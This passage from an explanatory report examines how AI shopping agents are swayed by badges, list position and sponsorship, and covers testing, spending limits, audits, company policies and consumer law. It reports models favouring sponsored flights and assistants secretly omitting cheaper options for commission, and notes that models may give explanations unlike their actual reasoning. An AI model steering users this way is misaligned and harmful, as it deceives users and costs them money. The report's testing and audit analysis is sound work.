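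An agent can also check a claim instead of deleting it. If a page says that a coffee machine is Wirecutter's top pick, the agent can look at Wirecutter. It can ignore "leading experts recommend it" unless the seller names the experts. Checking keeps useful endorsements and removes false ones, but it takes more time and requires reading more pages, each of which may have its own badges. It also doesn't stop an agent from giving a true claim too much weight. For example, GPT-4o preferred headphones described by how many buyers kept them, and that preference didn't depend on false information.

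Comparing options on fixed criteria deals more directly with the excessive weight a model can give to features like badges. The user or developer sets the criteria before the agent sees any products. For a coffee machine, the rule might be to reject any that costs over $150 including delivery, is rated below 4.3 stars or can't be returned, then take the cheapest of the rest. The agent enters those facts in a table, and ordinary software applies the rule. The table has no column for badges, so a badge can affect the result only if it makes the agent copy a fact wrongly, and a second program can check for that.

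Asking a model for a neutral comparison table before asking for a recommendation may help. In the flight-booking test by Maier, Sopa and colleagues, models almost stopped recommending the expensive sponsored flight when the user did this.

A model that follows fixed criteria also ignores any information they leave out. If its rule is to buy the cheapest machine, it will do so even when several reviewers report that the machine leaks. Sellers also have more reason to manipulate the facts that the criteria use, such as star ratings.

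When several options are suitable, software can choose among them at random. In a test by Blankenstein and colleagues, a small model, Qwen3-14B, listed the tools that could handle a request, and software picked one at random. Of the tools the model listed, 99.6% could do the job. The model found 89% of all the suitable tools, but only 77% when just two were suitable. GPT-4.1 Mini spread its choices much more evenly across the tools when it used this method.

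This achieves its purpose of protecting tool providers from arbitrary favoritism, but it protects the user less, because a tool that can do the job may still be slower or more expensive than the others. The model that makes the list can also be misled. In Wang's experiments, praise led small models to choose tools whose stated limits were far too low. Ordinary software should compare each tool's limits with the task's requirements, since it will reject a tool with a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file however well the tool is described.

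### What instructions can do

Telling an agent to ignore the presentation is much cheaper than any of this, but it doesn't work very well. Allouah and colleagues repeated their eight-product experiment with an added instruction not to be influenced by a product's position. In a third version, they also told the agent that the user was price sensitive. The table shows how much more a product in the top row could cost than it would in the bottom row and still sell equally well, calculated from their estimates:

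| Model | No instruction | Ignore position | Ignore position, and the user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

The instruction to ignore position left more than half of the premium in place for every model. Allouah and colleagues report that it made no statistically significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. But their figures imply that the top row's effect on Claude fell by about three standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce, so the instruction probably helped Claude a little.

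Telling the models that the user was price sensitive helped far more, even though this instruction didn't mention position. It mainly made the models give price more weight, so they would no longer pay a large premium for a product in a good position. It also nearly eliminated the effect of the "Overall Pick" tag on Claude and GPT-4.1. But it made the models less willing to pay for quality too. Without instructions, Claude would accept a price about 32% higher for a rating 0.1 stars higher, compared with only 4% when told the user was price sensitive.

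The user descriptions that Cherep and colleagues tested had similar strengths and weaknesses. When the description said that the user distrusted experts, nudges had almost no effect, while price and ratings still had a lot of influence. But this works by making the model ignore good experts as well as bad ones. Mentioning a tight budget made price dominate the choice.

A model may disregard an endorsement more easily than a position because the endorsement is a sentence it can identify, whereas nothing on the page indicates that the top row has made a product more attractive. Whatever the reason, stating preferences protects users more than listing biases to avoid, but users need to say how strong those preferences are. For example, "Pay up to $20 more for a clearly better rating" specifies a trade-off that a model would have to guess from "tight budget." Neither team tested instructions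 that specific.

### Testing before deployment

Because the effects vary so much between models, developers need to test the agent they plan to use. The basic test changes only the presentation and counts how many choices change. A developer might save 200 pairs of product pages and run the agent twice on each unchanged pair. If the agent chooses differently on 12 pairs, random variation changes about 6% of its choices. The developer then moves a badge from one product to the other in each pair and runs the agent again. If 50 choices change, or 25%, the badge probably accounts for about 19 percentage points.

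ABxLab, the page-editing system that Cherep and colleagues built, is suited to this test. The test should include some pairs in which the badged product is clearly worse or more expensive, since choosing the badged product when both are equal may not harm the user.

Recording where the changed choices go also helps. Ok and colleagues recommend reporting how often reordering changes an answer, how unevenly the changed answers are distributed, and accuracy, because a fix can improve one without improving the others. Tests also need enough trials, since an agent that changes none of its choices in 100 trials could still change about 3% of them in use.

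Test results go out of date when the model changes, sometimes without notice. Google's update of Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed the model's preference between the top and bottom rows. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed unusually erratic results from DeepSeek and had to repeat their experiments after finding that the company had updated the model between runs without changing its name. A developer can reduce this risk by using a fixed version where the provider offers one and repeating the tests on a schedule where it doesn't. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or evaluators report each agent's sensitivity to position, tags, price and ratings on public dashboards, so that others can see when it changes.

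The test also has to use the same interface and the same version of the model as the finished product, including any compression. The "Overall Pick" tag had a larger effect when agents received plain data than when they saw screenshots, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. Compressing a model can also change which questions are affected by reordering. Khan and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.20) between the questions on which reordering affected Qwen3-0.6B and those on which it affected the compressed copy. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the correlation was 0.64.

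### Spending limits and human confirmation

No test covers every page an agent will visit, so developers also need to limit the damage from a bad choice. A spending limit is most reliable when the payment system enforces it, because a web page that influences the agent can't override the limit. A limit of $150 per purchase stops an agent from buying a $900 coffee machine, but not from paying $140 for a machine with a badge when an equally good one costs $120. An agent that overpays by $5 on each of 200 purchases wastes $1,000, even if every purchase is within the limit. A monthly limit would cap total spending but wouldn't reveal the overpayment.

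A person asked to confirm the final order can notice the wrong size, a second item or a delivery charge that the store added by default. They can't notice a better product that the agent rejected, because the order doesn't show it. The order also doesn't show whether the agent chose a product because of a badge or its place in the top row. People also approve things they shouldn't. In the experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, they did so even with the clearest prompts.

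When an agent asks the user to confirm an order, it could also show the runner-up, the price difference and any claim it relied on but couldn't verify. The software could ask the user only when the agent's choice depends on how the options are presented. If the agent picks the same product regardless of the sequence in which the options are listed, with and without the badges, it can buy that product within its spending limit without asking, although an agent that is consistently wrong would also pass this check. If its choice changes, the agent probably rates the options about equally, and the user may have a preference that it doesn't know about.

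## Safeguards for people who choose with AI

Most safeguards for AI agents assume that whoever runs the agent wants it to choose impartially. A company that earns money from what its users buy may not want that. Safeguards for people therefore have to work even when the provider would prefer otherwise, and each one covers only some of the ways an assistant can steer:

| Safeguard | Steering it addresses | Evidence from people |
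|---|---|---|
| Disclosing payments | Paid recommendations | No significant effect in the e-book experiment |
| Keeping advertising out of advice | Slanted descriptions | Indirect support from the same experiment |
| Stating the selection criteria | Unexplained omissions | Proposed only |
| Access to the full set | Omitted options | Proposed only |
| Neutral ordering | Favored positions | Order alone had a small effect on e-book readers |
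| Easy refusal | Defaults and automatic purchases | People still approved many agent requests they should have refused |
| Outside audits | Any stage the auditor can observe | Researchers have tested models this way, but not the effect on users |

### Labels, separation and a way to see the rest

Salvi and colleagues predicted that "Sponsored" labels and a warning would make their chatbots less persuasive, but the labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. The researchers suspect readers didn't connect the labels with a bias in the chatbot's advice. Readers also can't tell from a label what the chatbot would have recommended without the payment.

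Disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure may still be worth requiring, because regulators and journalists can use it to decide what to investigate.

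There is better evidence for keeping advertising out of the advice. In the e-book experiment, most of the steering came from the chatbot's arguments for sponsored books, not from listing them first. A rule that let companies buy a place in the list, but not the chatbot's praise, would have prevented most of it. But the separation has to cover the whole conversation. In Li's shopping simulation, the model that made the recommendation had no information about which product was sponsored, yet loaded questions from another model still steered it.

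An assistant could also state its selection criteria. For example, it might say that it found forty laptops under $900, removed those with less than eight hours of battery life, and ranked the rest by price. The user can then object that battery life doesn't matter to them. This only helps if the assistant actually used those criteria. A model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it chose, so it is safer for ordinary software to apply the criteria and keep a record.

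When an assistant shortlists a few laptops out of forty, a link to all forty, with filters and sorting, makes it easier to find a better option that the assistant left out. Few people may use the link, but those who do can expose a bad shortlist.

People can also get a second opinion from an independent assistant, if stores allow it access. In August 2026, a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on the record before it, the court treated the user who directs the agent as the one accessing Amazon's systems under federal computer-fraud law.

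Random ordering is easy to implement, but it would probably do little for someone choosing from only five options, as in the e-book experiment. Being able to refuse easily matters more when the assistant can buy things. The "no" button should be as easy to find as the "yes" button, and silence shouldn't count as consent.

### Comparing shortlists with and without a sponsor

An audit can check whether a sponsor's payment keeps other products off an assistant's shortlists. The auditor gives the assistant the same 500 shopping requests twice, first without the payment and then with it. Suppose the best unsponsored product appears on 80% of the shortlists without the payment and 55% with it. If repeating the run without the payment changes the 80% figure by only a point or two, the payment probably caused most of the 25-point drop.

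The test should include requests for which the sponsored product is the best choice, as Li's did. In all 16 such cases, the recommender still chose the sponsored product after a loaded question, so all the harm came from the other 24 cases. An audit that counted every sponsored recommendation as a failure would have wrongly included those 16.

But only the provider can switch its own payments on and off. Outsiders can test a model by writing a sponsorship instruction themselves, as the flight-booking experiments did, but this doesn't reveal what instructions a real shopping service uses. They can also compare shortlists from before and after a sponsorship deal begins, though the model or the prices may have changed in the meantime. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing these systems is hard without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. A regulator with the power to demand those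 records could audit the systems much more effectively.

Even a complete transcript may not show whether a recommendation was right. Li could measure the harm because the simulation had assigned each user's preferences in advance. An auditor of a real service sees only what the user said, and two users with different priorities can give the same answer. Li suggests that it may be easier to verify whether products were removed from the list of candidates, since the auditor can compare two lists without knowing what users wanted.

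Li also tested an automatic check. After the user answered, the check calculated how much worse the recommended product could be than the best option under any set of priorities consistent with that answer. It approved the recommendation only if the largest possible loss was small. The check approved 34 of 40 recommendations after neutral questions and 16 of 40 after loaded ones. When it withheld approval, the assistant asked a second, neutral question, which almost eliminated the average loss.

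However, asking the neutral question first worked just as well and took fewer questions. The check also held back 12 of the 16 recommendations in which the sponsored product was the best. A simpler safeguard would be to review whether the assistant's questions covered the main differences between the products.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition aims for models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers". Developers include companies that build services on OpenAI's models. A shop that earns commission and a customer who wants the best deal have different needs, and this goal alone doesn't settle whose should come first. The edition also tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or omission.

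On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the change, argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A secretly slanted shortlist conflicts with both honesty and human agency. But outsiders can more easily test whether a model mentioned a commission than whether it respects human agency.

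OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). It promised to label the ads clearly, separate them from the answers, and keep them away from sensitive or regulated topics such as mental health. In *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its page on the tests, OpenAI says that ads support free access and don't change ChatGPT's answers. By May, it planned to expand the tests to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

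Commissions are a separate issue from ads. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid it a fee on each sale. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered the in-chat checkout that earned OpenAI the fee. OpenAI said this was to give users a better experience, which may be true, since buying without leaving the chat is convenient, but it also favored merchants who paid OpenAI.

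Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, or influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Companies that build on Claude can restrict what it helps with, but they may not turn it against its users. In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, sponsored links and unrequested product placements, and said that advertisers would not influence its answers.

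These documents describe what the companies intend, but tests show that models don't always behave that way. In the flight-booking experiment, models from both companies sometimes recommended the expensive sponsored flight when the operator suggested favoring sponsors. The Claude result predates the new constitution. It is also debatable whether following such a suggestion breaks OpenAI's rules, since a business can legitimately ask an assistant to promote its products.

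Outsiders can easily check whether an ad has a label and appears outside the answer, but checking that advertisers have no influence on the answer itself is much harder. They could ask the same questions on tiers with and without ads, using the same model on both. Similar answers would be reassuring, but couldn't rule out a bias that affects both tiers. Still, as OpenAI wrote in March 2026, publishing the intended behavior gives people something concrete to examine and question.

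### European law in force

Three European laws could apply to an assistant that steers its user. The most obvious is the AI Act, but its ban on manipulation is narrow. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques only if their objective or effect is to materially distort behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

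The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether small losses to a million buyers could add up to significant harm to a group. The Act's introduction says that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation. Outside such prohibitions, chatbots and customer service assistants face minimal obligations under the Act, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

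Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing, organizing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies whether or not users are harmed. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and shares it with the public, so Article 25 covers marketplaces but may not cover an assistant that answers one person in private.

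Article 25 also excludes any practice that the law on unfair commercial practices or the EU's data protection law already covers, which rules out much of online shopping. SVR Verbraucherfragen's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief from Germany's consumer affairs advisory council, uses the article as an example of unclear law because it is hard to tell which cases remain.

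The third law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, is probably the most useful. It applies to any business targeting consumers in the EU and covers misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. An omission is misleading if it leaves out important information that an average consumer needs and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive's test of material distortion closely resembles the AI Act's but does not require significant harm.

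A 2019 amendment requires a business that answers a consumer's online search to clearly disclose any advertisement and any payment made specifically to rank a product higher. According to the amendment's introduction, such a payment can be indirect, for example a higher commission per sale. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so the requirement could plausibly cover a chatbot's shortlist.

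### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing that directive with a Digital Fairness Act. As of early December, the Act is not law because the European Parliament and member state governments still have to agree on a text. Its rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), gives 2030 as the latest date for the whole Act to be binding.

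The proposal would keep the existing ban on misleading and aggressive practices. It would also apply a rule much like Article 25 to every business with an online interface, not only platforms, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In some cross-border cases, the Commission itself could fine businesses up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the list of practices banned in all circumstances would include ten dark patterns, such as presenting refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option seem like the only one.

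Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer without human intervention. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to approve every contract, approve only some (such as those above a certain price), or let the software act alone. They could change this setting at any time. The article's definition of such software doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition, so it may include simple programs that follow fixed rules. The article would exempt financial services.

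The most important clause for steering is Article 26(4)(b). It would require an agent to disclose when its provider earns money for suggesting a purchase, or has another stake in which seller gets the sale, and to get the consumer's approval, even if the consumer had let it act alone. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy things by itself, while one funded by commissions would have to ask every time it proposed a conflicted purchase. This would give companies a reason to avoid commissions, whether or not users read the disclosures.

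The law professor Christoph Busch, one of the experts in *Digitalregeln*, welcomes the proposal for covering AI buying agents, which he says the AI Act and the Digital Services Act leave out. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough where AI agents are involved. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. The approval clause illustrates the problem, because people often approve what an agent proposes, and frequent requests could make them less careful.

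### The United Kingdom and the United States

On March 9, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a report and business guidance on AI agents. Both treat an agent's conduct the same as a human's under consumer law, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). A company is therefore still responsible when its software produces misleading statements. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

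Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* explains that the guidance shows how the CMA intends to enforce the law, but isn't law itself. The guidance asks businesses to build consumer rights into their agents, monitor and test what the agents do, and fix problems quickly. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* lists the risks the CMA identified, including dark patterns that serve commercial goals at the consumer's expense, and people delegating purchases in ways they can no longer easily check.

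In the United States, the main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and doesn't mention AI. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

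The closest precedent for a biased shortlist is an FTC case that did not involve AI. The agency alleged that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told visitors its rankings were objective while selling higher positions to companies. LendEDU settled for $350,000 in 2020. In the largest recent case about interface design, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over allegations that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made canceling difficult. The FTC can evidently act against both misleading rankings and manipulative interfaces, but it cannot pursue every case, and users are unlikely to complain about products they never saw.

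### A missing coffee machine

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the best coffee machine under $300. A $190 machine suits them best, but its maker pays no commission. The assistant leaves that machine out and recommends a $250 one that earns the assistant's provider $20, though everything it writes about the machines it shows is true.

The AI Act probably doesn't prohibit this. Secretly leaving out the best answer could count as a deceptive technique, and it may well have led the user to buy something else, but overpaying by $60 is unlikely to be significant harm. An assistant that hid a much cheaper loan from someone in debt would come closer to causing such harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act probably doesn't apply either, since the assistant may not be a platform and unfair-practices law already covers the conduct.

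That leaves the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which the hidden commission could be a misleading omission. It could also break the rule on paid rankings if the commission is the reason one machine appeared and the other didn't. The provider might reply that it left out the $190 machine because of poor reviews, and a regulator would have trouble disproving this without internal records or a test with the commission switched off. In Britain, the CMA could examine the same facts under similar rules. In the United States, the case would be strongest if the provider had called its recommendations unbiased, as LendEDU allegedly did.

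If the assistant adds, "We earn a commission on this machine," the case against the provider becomes much weaker in all three places, although calling the machine the best available could still be misleading. The proposed Article 26 would add an approval step if the assistant can also make the purchase, but the user would approve the $250 machine without learning that the $190 one exists. These laws mostly require the provider to be honest about its own interests, not to find the best product for the user.

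### Whether an assistant should owe its user loyalty

A duty of loyalty would go further by requiring the assistant to put its user's interests ahead of its provider's. Trustees and many human agents already owe this duty. If they secretly take a commission from the other side of a deal, they generally can't keep it, even if the deal was fair. Legal 500 describes the proposed Article 26(4)(b) as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. It is a weak version, though, because the AI agent may still propose a purchase that involves a conflict of interest if it discloses the conflict and the user agrees.

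Courts don't impose a duty of loyalty on everyone who helps a customer. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for buyers while receiving commission from the lenders owed the buyers no such duty, since the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One buyer still won under a separate law on unfair credit agreements, partly because the undisclosed commission was very large.

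A store's own chatbot is like the car dealer, because customers can expect it to promote the store's products. An independent assistant that offers to search the whole market is more like a human agent. It makes sense to hold the independent assistant to a higher standard, provided the store's chatbot makes clear that it represents the store.

Loyalty requires the assistant to order, describe and leave out options for the user's benefit. It doesn't require neutrality, so it avoids the objection that a duty to present options neutrally would be impossible to meet because no presentation is neutral. The test is whether the shortlist would have been different without the payment, and that question has an answer even if there is no neutral way to list coffee machines.

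Another objection is that some steering helps people, as advocates of choice engines argue. A duty of loyalty would still let an assistant recommend one product, warn against an expensive loan or hide irrelevant laptops. The difficulty, as with choice engines, is deciding what the user's interests are. A workable duty would require the assistant to follow the user's stated goals, say when it disagrees, and leave the decision to the user.

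Evidence that disclosure may not change people's choices supports a duty stronger than disclosure. If people follow paid advice even when they know about the payment, their consent gives them little protection. A stricter rule would forbid payments from affecting the advice but allow labeled ads beside it. Commissions may help fund free assistants, so this rule could raise subscription prices or reduce the number of free services. Some users would reasonably accept a slightly worse coffee machine in return for a free assistant, but only if they knew how much worse it was.

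Loyalty also can't prevent mistakes that nobody profits from. An assistant that repeats a seller's "#1 best seller" badge as advice may still be designed to serve its user, so preventing this mistake requires better testing.

Providers could charge every seller the same flat fee per sale, which would remove much of the incentive to steer users deliberately. A provider that earns $5 whichever coffee machine the user buys has no financial reason to hide the $190 one. It would still have a reason to recommend a new machine to someone whose old one only needs cleaning.
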